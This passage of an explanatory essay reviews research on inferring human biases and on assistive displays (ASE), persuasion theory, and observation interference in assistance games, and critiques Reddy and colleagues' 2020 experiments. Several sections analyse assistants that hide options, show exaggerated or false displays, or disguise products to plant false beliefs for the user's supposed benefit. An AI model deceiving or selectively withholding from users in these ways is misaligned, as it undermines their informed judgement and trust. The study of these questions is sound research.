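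Economists have the same difficulty when they infer what people want from what they choose. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives a formula for counting the unknowns and the observable facts. In a problem with ten states and three actions, a complete record of behaviour supplies 20 independent numbers, while the person's preferences, patience and beliefs about what each action leads to amount to 321 unknowns. A common way to reduce the unknowns is to assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The designer of a corrective display can't assume this, because it would rule out the bias that the display is meant to correct.

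### Attempts to learn biases

One approach is to list the possible biases in advance. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) allow for false beliefs and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, and infer these together with the person's preferences. This can work if the person's real bias is on the list.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, let a neural network learn the whole planner instead of using a list. They tested this on simulated people in small grid worlds. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that without extra assumptions "you basically just get nonsense". Software that pursued the inferred preferences earned about zero reward on average, the same as it would have earned with random preferences. The team tried two remedies.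 The first trained the network to plan perfectly before fitting it to the behaviour, in the hope that it would stay close to rational. The second supplied the true preferences for half of the tasks, so that the network could learn the biases there and apply them to the rest. ASE resembles the second remedy, with the player's stated goal as the known preference.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, also used tasks with known goals, but they looked for wrong ideas about how the controls work. They assumed that a player chooses each action with probability

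$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is how good action $a$ looks in state $s$ to someone with the player's idea of the physics. An action that looks one unit better is about 2.7 times as likely. The method searches for the imagined physics that best explains the player's choices. With only one goal, it could conclude that the player expects every key to lead straight to the goal, since that would explain any choice. They therefore used several goals, and in some experiments they also kept the imagined physics close to the real physics. In simulations, more goals made the estimates more accurate. Staying close to the real physics helped when the simulated person's ideas were in fact close to it.

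Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites. In the model that best fit their actions, they imagined the game running more slowly than it did. Software that used this model to infer what each key press was meant to achieve, and then carried out that intention, produced more successful landings and fewer crashes. But it also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, and slower flight might help players whatever they believe about the game.

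Two years later, the same three researchers attributed poor landings in this game to players misjudging the craft's tilt. The tasks differed, since the 2018 players had to reach a landing site and the 2020 players only had to keep the craft level. But each study allowed for only one kind of error, so neither could have led to the other's explanation.

If nobody can ask the person about their goal, software can try to infer goals and beliefs together. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) lists every combination of a goal and a starting state, gives each a prior probability, and multiplies it by the probability of each action the person takes, given that combination. It assumes the person always knows the true state, so a display designer would have to add the biases to the list. Even then, two explanations that predict the same actions would keep the relative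 odds they started with. For example, if gentle pilots and pilots who misjudge the tilt land the same way, and the designer initially thought gentle pilots were three times as common, watching a thousand landings wouldn't change that ratio.

A bias can also make a person's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational person moves away from a hole whatever they prefer, so their choice reveals nothing about their preferences. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which shows what they want. Similarly, an experimenter who wants to tell two biases apart should look for situations in which the biases lead to different actions.

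### Separating perception from cost

Perception scientists study a similar problem in simpler tasks. Someone who keeps throwing short of a target may expect targets to be near, or may mind overshooting more than undershooting. Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors*, simulated such people, so they knew the true expectations and preferences. When they inferred both from the throws, an error in one estimate could offset an error in the other. Their estimate of either one improved when they supplied the true value of the other.

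Their remedy is to make the target harder to see on some trials, for example by lowering its contrast. People rely more on their expectations when they can't see the target well, but the costs stay the same. In a simulation with a cost for effort, 45 trials at each of two levels of visibility gave good estimates of both the expectation and the cost. The estimates were less certain with 90 trials at a single level.

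The same method could partly separate the two pilots. A pilot who expects the craft to be nearly level will shrink each reading towards zero. If that expectation has a spread of $\tau$ and the reading has noise of $\sigma$, Bayes' rule gives

$$g = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Suppose separate tests show that $\sigma$ is 2° for a sharp indicator and 4° for a blurred one. Suppose also that blurring the indicator reduces a pilot's average correction for a 10° tilt from 8° to 5°. Only $\tau$ = 4° fits that drop. $g$ is then 0.8 for the sharp indicator and 0.5 for the blurred one, so $k$ must be 1. A gentle pilot who took each reading at face value would correct by 8° on average in both cases.

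This assumes that the pilot steers as firmly when unsure as when sure, but a cautious pilot might not. It also detects only the shrinking that comes from expectations, so blurring won't reveal a pilot's fixed wrong idea of what the indicator's angle means.

Estimating the bias also requires a value for the noise. *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks* (2021) allows for either measuring the noise separately or inferring it from the same behaviour. Measuring it separately is safer, because Straub and colleagues found that even in a simple version of their model, the behaviour was not enough to determine both the noise and the spread of the person's expectations.

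Real data are harder to interpret than simulated data. Straub and colleagues applied their method to three earlier experiments and showed one person's results from each. The first person threw bean bags and overshot near targets but undershot distant ones, which fits an expectation close to the average distance of 2.15 metres. The second slid a virtual puck, and the data could not show which costs mattered to them. The third had to produce a given force, and the expectation the method inferred varied greatly with the cost the researchers assumed.

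In August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found little work on whether people act poorly because they can't work out the best action or because they believe the wrong things. They cite two 2025 studies that favour the second explanation, one of professional tennis players and one of people in laboratory experiments.

### Evidence that would break the tie

The most direct test is to ask the pilot for the angle. If the indicator leans by 10°, the gentle pilot should answer "ten degrees" and the other pilot "seven". But people's spoken estimates of distance don't match how far they walk, so the angle a pilot reports may not be the one they act on.

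A calibration trial tests perception without using the thrusters. The pilot could look at the indicator and then tilt a hand-held board to the same angle. If the pilot perceives 70% of every tilt on the screen, matching the indicator with a second line on the screen would not reveal this bias. The same error would affect both lines, so the pilot would set the second line to the correct angle.

A task with a known goal helps if the goal also determines how firmly to steer. Both pilots want to land level, so knowing their goal doesn't distinguish them. A practice game could allow one burst of the thrusters, make fuel free and award points only for the final angle. The gentle pilot would then have no reason to hold back, so any remaining shortfall would have to come from misjudging the tilt or the thrusters. The tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite relies on a similarly clear goal. It could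 infer what servers believed about their chances with each serve direction because they can reasonably be assumed to have wanted only to win the game, but it also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take.

### One model for everyone or one for each person

In the navigation game, Reddy and colleagues pooled data from several players because each player's data were too noisy alone. They could do this because they had given every player the same incomplete map. In Lunar Lander, where players' natural biases could differ, they fitted each player separately, using ten runs without the assistant and five with it.

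Pooling is riskier when people's biases differ. Suppose one pilot perceives 50% of the tilt and another 90%, and the assistant uses the average of 70% for both. For a 10° tilt, it shows 14.3°. This cuts the first pilot's error from 5° to 2.9° but raises the second's from 1° to 2.9°, so the average error only falls from 3° to 2.9°.

A compromise is to start from the group average and give the individual's data more weight as the data accumulate. If pilots average 70% with a spread of 20 points, and a new pilot's first runs suggest 90% give or take 20, the best estimate is 80%. If the pilot's data still suggest around 90% after more runs, but now give or take 5, the best estimate rises to 89%. This reduces random error, but it doesn't help with the gentle pilot, whose own runs will keep producing the wrong estimate.

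In the navigation game, Reddy and colleagues also tested an assistant that never learned the players' bias and wrongly assumed that they knew where everything was. It kept mentioning unique objects that were missing from the players' maps. Players rated its guidance 5.5 out of 7 for helpfulness, compared with 6.0 for messages chosen without an assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant that had learned the bias scored 6.9.

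A model can also confuse a person's mistakes with their preferences. Shah told Filan that software that treats all mistakes as random will interpret a systematic mistake as something the person wanted. ASE is prone to the opposite error of interpreting something the person wanted, such as gentle steering, as a mistake.

Such an error may go unnoticed until the task changes. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose designers infer human preferences from city driving without separating them from the way city traffic behaves. The car may drive well in the city but badly in the countryside. Similarly, the wrong model of the gentle pilot predicts every thruster correction perfectly. But if the rules require the pilot to abandon the landing when the craft tilts by more than 12°, the exaggerated display will make this pilot abandon a safe landing at 10°.

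## What theory says about informing someone who misreads evidence

Even with an exact model of a person's bias, a robot may be unable to correct it by telling the truth. Persuasion economists have worked out how far honest information can change someone's beliefs. In their standard model, a sender commits in advance to a rule for which signal to send in each state of the world. A receiver who knows the rule sees the signal, updates her belief by Bayes' rule and acts. The sender chooses how much the signals reveal but can't fool her, because she knows how often each signal comes up in each state.

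Suppose a company rents out a robot and wants its driver to stop and check the ground as often as possible. A steep slope lies ahead 25% of the time, and the driver stops only if she thinks the chance of one is at least 60%. The company can fit a warning light that comes on before every steep slope and before two-ninths of the level stretches. The light is on 42% of the time, and when it is on, the chance of a steep slope is exactly 60%. When it is off, the driver knows the ground is level.

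The driver's average belief is 0.42 × 60% + 0.58 × 0%, or 25%, which is the prior. Her average belief equals the prior under every rule the company could choose. If a signal raises her belief, its absence must lower it, so the company can't make her believe 60% all the time.

### Receivers who update wrongly

People often depart from Bayes' rule, so de Clippel and Zhang (2022) extended the model in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* to receivers who make mistakes. They concentrate on mistakes that turn each correct belief into a particular wrong one, whatever signal produced it. A sender who knows this conversion can plan as usual, using correct beliefs that average to the prior, and then work out what the receiver will believe instead. Many familiar biases fit this pattern, such as moving too little in response to evidence or starting from the wrong prior. Counting copies of the same evidence as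 independent does not fit, as a driver might do with two gauges that run off one sensor.

Some of these biases break the rule about averages. People who neglect base rates give the prior too little weight, which de Clippel and Zhang represent by raising it to a power below one. Suppose the power is one half and the prior is 25%. A message that is equally likely in both states should leave the person's belief at 25%, but instead moves it to √0.25 / (√0.25 + √0.75), or 37%. For such a person, an uninformative message such as "there is a wall ahead" could be worse than no message.

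Biases can also make it risky to replace evidence with advice. If someone who reasons correctly would turn left after hearing either of two messages, they would also turn left after hearing only that one of the two was true. A sender could therefore say "turn left" in both cases. De Clippel and Zhang give a counterexample with three states and a receiver who overreacts to evidence. She takes the same action after either of two signals, but a different action when the sender merges them into one recommendation.

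Biased people are not always easier to persuade. A sender does best with a receiver who believes whatever she hears, and worst with one who never changes her mind. De Clippel and Zhang proved that between these extremes, for a large class of biases, no bias is better for the sender in every situation than another bias or than correct updating.

### The ceiling on honest signals

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a receiver who moves only part of the way towards the correct belief, such as a merchant who discounts an online marketplace's fraud warnings. If the prior is $\mu_0$ and the correct belief after a signal is $\nu$, the receiver believes

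$$\hat{\nu} = \alpha\,\nu + (1 - \alpha)\,\mu_0$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way she moves. In their main numerical example, the prior is 25%, the receiver acts at 60%, and $\alpha$ is 0.7.

If these numbers describe the robot's driver, a warning that justifies a 60% belief in a steep slope raises her belief only to 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 49.5%, and she drives on. For her to reach 60%, the warning must justify a belief of 75%. The company therefore has to cut the false alarms from two-ninths of the level stretches to one-ninth, so the light comes on 33% of the time instead of 42%. Even proof of a steep slope would raise her belief only to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 77.5%, so if she stopped only at 80%, no honest signal could stop her.

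An assistant designed to give the driver an accurate estimate faces a tighter limit, because its sensors rarely provide proof. If the sensor readings indicate a 70% chance of a steep slope, an honest display leads her to estimate only 56.5%, so she drives on when she should stop. Rewording the message doesn't help, since no honest report can present the evidence as supporting more than 70%. A false display of 89% would bring her estimate to 70%, provided she assumes it is honest.

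Even a false display can't raise this driver's estimate above 77.5%, because it can't show a probability above 100%. A display can exaggerate more on a scale such as tilt, because the indicator can lean further than the craft, and ASE relies on this.

The 77.5% ceiling applies to a single signal. If the driver treats 77.5% as her new starting point and then receives separate proof, she moves to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.775, or about 93%. Azrieli and Das (2025) proved in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that giving information in steps can benefit the sender in several settings when the receiver updates wrongly, but never when she follows Bayes' rule. An honest display might therefore move the person's belief further by presenting separate pieces of evidence one after another, provided she treats each new belief as her starting point.

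### How the sender learns the bias

Much of this work assumes that the sender knows how the receiver updates, as *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) does. In Pan and colleagues' model, the sender doesn't know $\alpha$ and sees only what the receiver does after each signal. If a warning is slightly too weak, the driver doesn't stop, but if it is stronger than necessary, she still stops and the company loses only the chance to issue a few more. So the sender should mostly start with strong warnings and weaken them gradually.

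With the numbers above, their algorithm would first take two large steps, trying warnings worth 61% and 74%, which would both be too weak. It would then go back to strong warnings and take smaller steps, trying 91%, 84% and 79%. All three would stop the driver, so the company would know that she needs a warning worth between 74% and 79%. The steps shrink very quickly after that.

The sender's total loss, compared with knowing $\alpha$ from the start, grows in proportion to log log *T*, where *T* is the number of rounds. Pan and colleagues also proved that no method's loss can grow more slowly. If the sender instead halves the range of possible values each time, the loss can grow like log *T*. For a million rounds, log *T* is about 20 in base 2, and log log *T* is about 4.

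The sender can work out $\alpha$ only because it knows that the driver stops at 60%. A driver who updates correctly but stops only at 75% would respond to each of these warnings just as this one does. The company has no reason to tell the two drivers apart, because the same warning works on both. An assistant meant to make beliefs accurate must distinguish them, and it faces the same difficulty as with the gentle pilot and the pilot who misjudges the tilt.

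### Whether the receiver benefits

Pan and colleagues proved that honest signals never leave a receiver with this kind of bias worse off on average than no signals, even if the sender is selfish. This is because her belief always lies between the prior and the correct belief. If stopping seems worthwhile to her when she believes 60%, it is even more worthwhile when the correct figure is 75%. The guarantee does not extend to someone who overreacts. A driver who moved 130% of the way from the prior to the correct belief would stop after a warning that justified a belief of only 52%, even though stopping is worthwhile for her only from 60%.

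Underreacting can help a driver when the sender is selfish. The driver who updates correctly gets warnings worth exactly 60%, the point at which stopping and driving on are equally good, so she gains nothing from them. The driver who underreacts gets warnings worth 75%, which help her. De Clippel and Zhang report a similar result for a firm and its customers, in which a customer biased against the product may do better on average. But if the sender shared the drivers' goals, it would give both of them its best evidence, and underreacting could only do harm.

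A receiver who misreads evidence can gain or lose when the sender knows her bias. In Pan and colleagues' example, the receiver starts with a belief of 10%, and she responds moderately once she believes 20% and drastically once she believes 50%. The sender wants the drastic response, so a sender who thinks she updates correctly provides evidence worth 50%, meaning that it would bring someone who read it correctly to that belief. If she moves only a fifth of the way there, she reaches 18% and does nothing. A sender who knew this would settle for the moderate response and provide evidence worth 60%, which would raise the receiver's average payoff from 0 to 0.33. If she moves a third of the way, however, evidence worth 50% is more than enough for the moderate response. A sender who knew this would provide evidence worth only 40%, and the receiver's average payoff would fall from 0.30 to 0.25.

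### An assistant that shares the person's goals

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) shows that even an assistant with no selfish motives should sometimes show a person less than it could. In the paper's games, a person and an assistant receive the same score, but only the person knows what earns points, and each may see things that the other can't.

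They say that an assistant's action interferes with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the immediate score but given the person a strictly more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the state. For example, a sharp photograph is more informative than a blurred copy because anyone can make the copy by blurring the original, but nobody can recover all the original's detail from the copy.

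An assistant may interfere with what a person sees because it knows something that it can't say. In one example, a person asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. Only some of them work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove entries from the list. Its best strategy is to hide the incompatible versions. The person can then pick any version she sees, without knowing that the assistant altered the list. If the assistant knows nothing that the person doesn't, and she makes the best use of what she sees, it never has to interfere.

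An assistant may also interfere to find out what the person wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that differ only in the brand of their ordinary processors, which matters little to her. Later the assistant must choose for her between a computer built around a graphics processor and one built around an ordinary processor, which matters ten times as much. If she sees both current computers as they are, her choice reveals nothing about the later one. The assistant can instead disguise one of them as a graphics machine and see which she picks. She loses at most one point now, and the assistant no longer has to guess about a choice worth ten. The disguise also gives her a false belief about the computers, so the goal of ASE, which is only to make beliefs accurate, gives no reason to use it.

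### The manual and the summary

The remaining reason to interfere is that people make mistakes. For example, a person has to choose between two settings for a computer command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which tells her only which setting is better. From the summary she can work out that the better setting is worth 4 on average.

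Emmons and colleagues assume that she chooses each setting with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is how much she expects to gain from it and $\beta$ measures how rational she is. At $\beta$ = 0 she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the better setting more reliably. The results below are for $\beta$ = 1.

| What she reads | Chance of choosing the better setting | Average score |
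|---|---|---|
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, when the better setting is worth 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Manual, both cases together | 86.5% | 3.86 |
| Summary | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The summary works better because she never learns from it that the choice hardly matters. The calculation does not depend on the manual's length, although Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. She understands both documents perfectly and chooses carelessly only when little is at stake. An ASE-style optimised display would not help her, because her beliefs contain no error to correct. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (2022) studies persuasion with the same sort of receiver, who updates correctly but chooses with some randomness.

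The advantage of the summary also depends on how rational she is. At $\beta$ = 0.1, the manual gives an average of 2.60 and the summary 2.39. The summary gives the higher average once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.77. Emmons and colleagues proved that extra information never hurts someone who chooses almost at random. For someone who is close to perfectly rational, it hurts slightly if it reveals how much better the best option is without changing which option is best. An assistant that overestimates a person's rationality could therefore withhold the manual from someone who would benefit from it.

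### Choosing among five products

Hiding things can also waste what the person knows. To study this, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product has two ratings, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees the first rating of every product. The assistant sees the second rating of some products, and all it can do is hide products from her. She chooses among the rest using only their first ratings, with the same sort of randomness as before.

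Each setting had 30,000 trials. When the assistant knew two of the second ratings and the person chose almost at random, it did best by hiding four of the five products, which left her no choice. This was because a random pick from all five is worth 1.00 on average, while the assistant's best guess is worth about 1.21. Hiding products did more harm as the person became more rational. An assistant that knew none of the second ratings lowered the average score with every product it hid, while an assistant that knew more of the ratings had reason to hide more products.

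If the person always picks the highest rating she can see, a short calculation gives the exact averages:

| Products hidden | Assistant knows no second ratings | Assistant knows all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Even an assistant that knows every product's second rating does best when it leaves the simulated shopper two or three products to choose from, because only she can see the first ratings. She never wonders why a product is missing, though a real shopper might. Emmons and colleagues tested only this game and used no human subjects.

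### When the person knows what the assistant is doing

If a person knows that the assistant's policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) is to hide exactly the incompatible CUDA versions, she can infer that every version on the list is compatible. She could not have learned this from the full list. Each act of hiding, considered alone, interferes with her observations, but the policy as a whole does not.

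Emmons and colleagues proved that when a person and an assistant both play as well as possible, the assistant never needs a policy that interferes as a whole. If another policy had the same effects but gave the person more information, the assistant could switch to it, and the person could ignore the extra information and act as before. The proof assumes that ignoring information is easy and that the person makes the best use of what she sees. So it doesn't cover the careless reader of the manual or the person who just picks the computer she prefers. In those examples, the assistant's best policy does interfere as a whole.

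Knowing the assistant's policy also lets a person form calibrated beliefs, meaning that the things she considers 70% likely turn out true 70% of the time. She may be less certain than she would have been with more information, but the assistant hasn't misled her. Emmons and colleagues therefore use the term "interference" rather than "deception". However, her beliefs will be calibrated only if she reasons correctly from what she is shown, and people with the biases that optimised displays are meant to correct often won't.

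Another of their examples resembles an altered instrument. A crude thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and a random number above zero when it is warm. The assistant has better information and replaces the number with its own estimate of the temperature. This erases the thermometer's signal, but a person who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the new number than from the old one.

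Someone who knows that an indicator always leans 1.43 times as far as the craft loses no information, because she can divide by 1.43 to get the craft's actual tilt. She can't do this at the end of the scale, where all large tilts look the same, or if the factor changes without her knowledge. Selecting what to show, however, usually does destroy information. For example, even someone who knows why versions go missing from the CUDA list can't tell whether a particular missing version is incompatible or was never available.

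A person who knows how the display was rescaled can undo the rescaling, so it does not mislead them. But undoing it also means the display no longer corrects their misreading of the evidence.

### What a communication channel changes

An assistant that could talk to the person would not need to hide CUDA versions, because it could tell her which ones are compatible. Emmons and colleagues proved that if the assistant can send unlimited messages without penalty, and the person makes the best use of them, the assistant never has to interfere in order to share what it knows. If the person can also send messages, the assistant never has to interfere to learn her preferences. ASE gives players a limited way to send such messages by asking about their goals after each run.

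Communication also makes planning easier. Finding the best pair of strategies is extremely hard when each side knows things the other doesn't, but sharing everything turns it into a problem with a single decision-maker. In practice, messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter. These proofs also don't show that talking would correct a bias. A pilot who hears "ten degrees" may know the right number and still steer by the smaller angle she perceives.

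### Withholding information from someone who is not paying attention

Unlike the person reading the manual in Emmons and colleagues' work, who takes in everything on the page, the person in *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) finds that processing information takes effort and so chooses what to ignore. Lipnowski and colleagues proved that a well-meaning adviser should always share all the information if there is only one issue to learn about, such as whether a slope is safe. If there are several issues, the adviser can sometimes help by withholding information about some of them, so that the person attends to what matters more.

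A follow-up, *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), works out what to withhold. A teacher prepares a student for an exam in which the right answer to each question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may give any number between −1 and 1, and scores 4 minus the squared error. The student wants a high score but also wants to avoid the effort of learning, which equals $\kappa$ times the squared distance between their beliefs before and after. The teacher cares only about the score.

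If the three answers are equally common, the formulas in the paper give the following best policies:

| Cost of attention ($\kappa$) | What the teacher should do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 | Reveal every answer |
| 0.5 to 0.86 | Present some true and false answers as uncertain |
| 0.86 to 1.5 | Present all uncertain answers as true, or all as false |
| 1.5 to 2 | Present some uncertain answers as true and the rest as false |
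| Above 2 | Nothing helps, because the student ignores everything |

Suppose $\kappa$ is 0.7. If the teacher reveals everything, the student bothers to learn only whether each question leans towards true or false. They answer ⅔ or −⅔ every time and score 3.78 on average. If the teacher instead presents about 14% of the true and false answers as uncertain, the student finds the lesson just worth their full attention and scores 3.91. The student knows the teacher's policy, so they know that an answer presented as uncertain is really uncertain only 79% of the time.

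This differs from some of Reddy and colleagues' user models, where a person can take in only one item. The student could learn everything but chooses not to, so the teacher has to predict what the student will ignore as well as what they can absorb. Withholding information never makes the student better off by their own reckoning, because a student who has all the information can ignore any of it. At $\kappa$ = 0.7, the teacher's policy raises the exam score by 0.13 but requires 0.20 more effort from the student.

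## The 2020 experiments with simulated and real users

Even a display that is provably best for an imagined user has to be tested to find out whether anyone steers better with it. Reddy and colleagues first tested ASE in 2020, on simulated users and twelve real people. Both groups did better with ASE than with a plain display. Only the simulations show that beliefs also became more accurate, because the experimenters could read the simulated users' beliefs directly but not the real people's.

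### A simulated walk through a house

In the main simulation, an assistant guides a blind person across one floor of a house to a randomly chosen goal. The person starts with no idea which of 1,640 combinations of position and heading they are in. At each step the assistant names one object. The person knows where every object is, updates their estimate of their position and heading by Bayes' rule, and follows what seems to be the shortest path to the goal. A run lasts at most 100 steps.

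The plain guide named a visible object at random, so it often mentioned walls, floors and ceilings. ASE tended to name landmarks such as gym equipment, paintings and showers. A third guide sent random messages. The table gives averages over 100 runs.

| | Plain guide | ASE | Random messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Steps taken | 71 | 39 | 100 |
| Log-likelihood of the true state | −1.70 | −0.72 | −20.44 |

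The last row gives the logarithm of the probability that the simulated person assigned to their true position and heading. A value of −1.70 corresponds to a probability of about 18%, and −0.72 to about 49%. Someone who had heard nothing would score −7.40, so the random messages were much worse than silence. They probably named objects that weren't in view, which would lead the person to rule out the right place.

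Failed runs seem to count as 100 steps. If so, the plain guide's successful runs took about 60 steps on average, and ASE still shortened the walk by about a third.

The gain in accuracy isn't very surprising, since the assistant had an exact model of the simulated person. The size of the gain is more informative, because the guide went from failing a quarter of the time to never failing. But the simulated person always acted sensibly on their belief, as ASE assumes, and a real person might not.

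### Longer delays and a less familiar reader

Reddy and colleagues also simulated a skilled driver in the driving game, where the video alternates between running normally and freezing. They varied the length of each freeze from zero to 20 time steps (one second). The driver scored higher and estimated the state more accurately with ASE's predicted picture than with the frozen one, especially when the freezes were long.

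Longer freezes still hurt the driver's performance, because the assistant's predictions were less accurate further ahead. Reddy and colleagues measured this effect by comparing ASE with an ideal version that could show the true current picture. The ideal version did better, so some of the remaining harm came from prediction errors rather than from replacing the picture.

In both of these simulations, the assistant knew how the user formed beliefs. With the simulated reader of handwritten digits, the assistant had to learn this, because the reader's network had learned to name digits, while its own had learned to redraw them. It eventually learned enough to give better help, but it used far more data than one person could supply.

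Reddy and colleagues plot results for roughly 2,000 to 10,000 recorded digits, but each person in their human study read only 25. Collecting even 2,000 digits would take 80 people, who would all have to read the same way. The experiments with people therefore used much simpler user models.

### Four tasks for twelve people

Eleven men and one woman, with an average age of 25, took part in the human study. Each task had its own comparison and measure.

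| Task | Comparison | Measure | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | ASE's order of rows against a random order | Correct guesses | F(1, 5452) = 7.97, p < 0.01 |
| Driving | Predicted picture against frozen picture | Game score | F(1, 11) = 41.01, p < 0.001 |
| Grid navigation | ASE's messages against a plain guide's | Time to reach the goal | F(1, 11) = 18.02, p < 0.01 |
| Lunar Lander | ASE's indicator against the true one | Average tilt | F(1, 11) = 6.30, p < 0.05 |

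F compares the size of an effect with how much it varies, and p is the chance of an F at least that large if the displays made no difference. For the last three tasks, we can also calculate the ratio of the average improvement to its spread (standard deviation) across people. It was about 1.8 in driving, 1.2 in navigation and 0.7 in Lunar Lander. If the improvements followed a bell curve, about one Lunar Lander player in four would do worse with ASE.

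People saw a digit one row at a time and guessed what it was after each of the 28 rows. The rows came from top to bottom, in random order, or in ASE's order, which tended to start with rows near the middle that contained a lot of ink. The experimenters mixed the three orders at random, so practice couldn't favour any of them.

ASE did much better than the top-to-bottom order, but that order is easy to beat because the top rows reveal little. Compared with random rows, ASE raised people's accuracy only from 71.7% to 74.2%, or 0.7 more correct guesses out of 28, which Reddy and colleagues say was not a substantial gain. They call the lower figure "unassisted", although the test they describe compared ASE with random rows.

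The p-value also makes this small gain look more certain than it is. The figure of 5,452 shows that the test counted individual guesses rather than people. Someone who thinks a digit is a 7 after twelve rows will probably still think so after thirteen, so the second guess adds little evidence.

In the driving experiment, each person did three 50-second runs with the frozen picture and three with ASE, and the experimenters varied which came first. The score rewarded covering new stretches of road and penalised going off the road. With the frozen picture, people tended to hold the wheel steady through each quarter-second freeze, whereas with ASE they kept adjusting it.

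This is the strongest of the four results, and people noticed the difference. Their agreement that they could often tell the car's current position rose from 3.50 to 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7. This rating measures their confidence, not whether they were right.

Another answer casts doubt on the user model's assumption that people take the frozen picture as current. Without ASE, people rated the statement that they could tell the picture was sometimes delayed 6.83 out of 7. They may have known this and still been unable to help reacting to the old picture, as Reddy and colleagues think. Or they may have realised that they didn't know where the car was, and waited for the next live picture before steering. ASE would help in both cases, but it would correct a false belief only in the first.

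**Navigation.** Players moved around a five-by-five grid and had to work out their position and heading from messages about objects in front of them. Of the 78 objects, 26 were missing from the players' map, 26 appeared on it in several places, and 26 appeared once each. After three practice runs, each player did five runs of up to 25 steps with each of three guides: a plain one, an ASE assistant that assumed the map was complete, and one that had learned which objects the player didn't know.

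The last assistant mentioned only objects that appeared once on the map, and players reached the goal sooner with it than with the plain guide. Their agreement that they could often infer their position and heading rose from 5.50 to 6.83, and their agreement that they often forgot where they believed they were fell from 3.17 to 1.42. The assistant that assumed a complete map produced no significant change in either rating. The plotted results cover 55 runs, or eleven players with five runs each, but the statistical test is consistent with twelve players.

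**Lunar Lander.** The experimenters blended the craft's body into the background, so players had to rely mainly on the tilt indicator. After five practice runs, each player did ten runs with the true indicator and then ten with ASE's, each up to ten seconds long. ASE learned to exaggerate the tilt by a different amount for each player, and the craft tilted less on average.

Players' agreement that they could tell when the craft was tilted rose from 5.67 to 6.33. Their agreement that they could straighten it before it tilted out of control hardly changed, from 4.42 to 4.58. The p-value for the average tilt works out at about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test but above the 0.0125 required by a strict correction for four tests.

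### Practice, pooled data and planted biases

In navigation and Lunar Lander, the assistant that had learned the player's bias was always tested last, because it needed the earlier runs to learn from. By then a navigation player had finished 13 runs, including practice, and a lander player 15, so players might have improved even without the assistant.

Reddy and colleagues reply with a plot of performance run by run. Performance stays roughly level until ASE is introduced and then improves sharply, whereas practice would normally bring gradual improvement. This is a reasonable answer, but the lander plot shows the tilt only at time step 80, which they chose because the gains tend to appear around then. This will make the jump look larger than it would in a plot of the whole run. The sudden change also doesn't rule out that players tried harder when they saw something new on the screen.

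An experimenter could find out whether practice caused the improvement by switching the assistant off again for a final ten runs. If it did, the improvement would remain. In navigation, later players could have started with ASE, because the user model came from pooled data and earlier players had already supplied some.

The pooling also limits what the navigation result can show. The assistant had to learn only one fact about the whole group, while a real guide would have to learn which landmarks each traveller doesn't know.

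In three of the four tasks, the experimenters created the difficulty by hiding most of the digit, freezing the video, or removing objects from the map. They also gave each user model the right form for the difficulty, which can't be guaranteed outside the laboratory. Only Lunar Lander tested a difficulty that players already had, and its statistical evidence is the weakest of the three tasks whose statistics counted people rather than guesses.

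The study also didn't compare ASE with simple rules that need no user model, so it's unclear how much of the benefit required one. For digits, showing the middle rows first might work as well as ASE's order. A guide could mention objects that appear only once on the player's map. In Lunar Lander, the natural comparison would be an indicator that exaggerates by the same amount for everyone. Without it, we can't tell whether fitting the exaggeration to each player helped.

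The twelve participants were also a narrow group, with an average age of 25 and very few women. The study included no blind travellers and no real robots, though Reddy and colleagues had both in mind.

### Better play is not proof of better beliefs

The most important limit, which Reddy and colleagues state themselves, is that they don't know whether people did better because their beliefs became more accurate or because of something else about the display. They suggest that future experiments measure beliefs more directly. Reddy repeated both points in his 2022 dissertation but didn't add such a measurement.

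In Lunar Lander, for example, the players may have been gentle pilots, in which case the exaggeration would have misled them, but there are at least two other explanations.

One possible explanation is that the exaggeration made small tilts easier to see. A player may not notice a lean of 2°, but an indicator that shows it as 6° is hard to miss. The player would then react sooner, but might also think that the craft was leaning by 6°. Reddy and colleagues' assumption that slight tilts are harder to notice than severe ones fits this explanation at least as well as it fits a bias.

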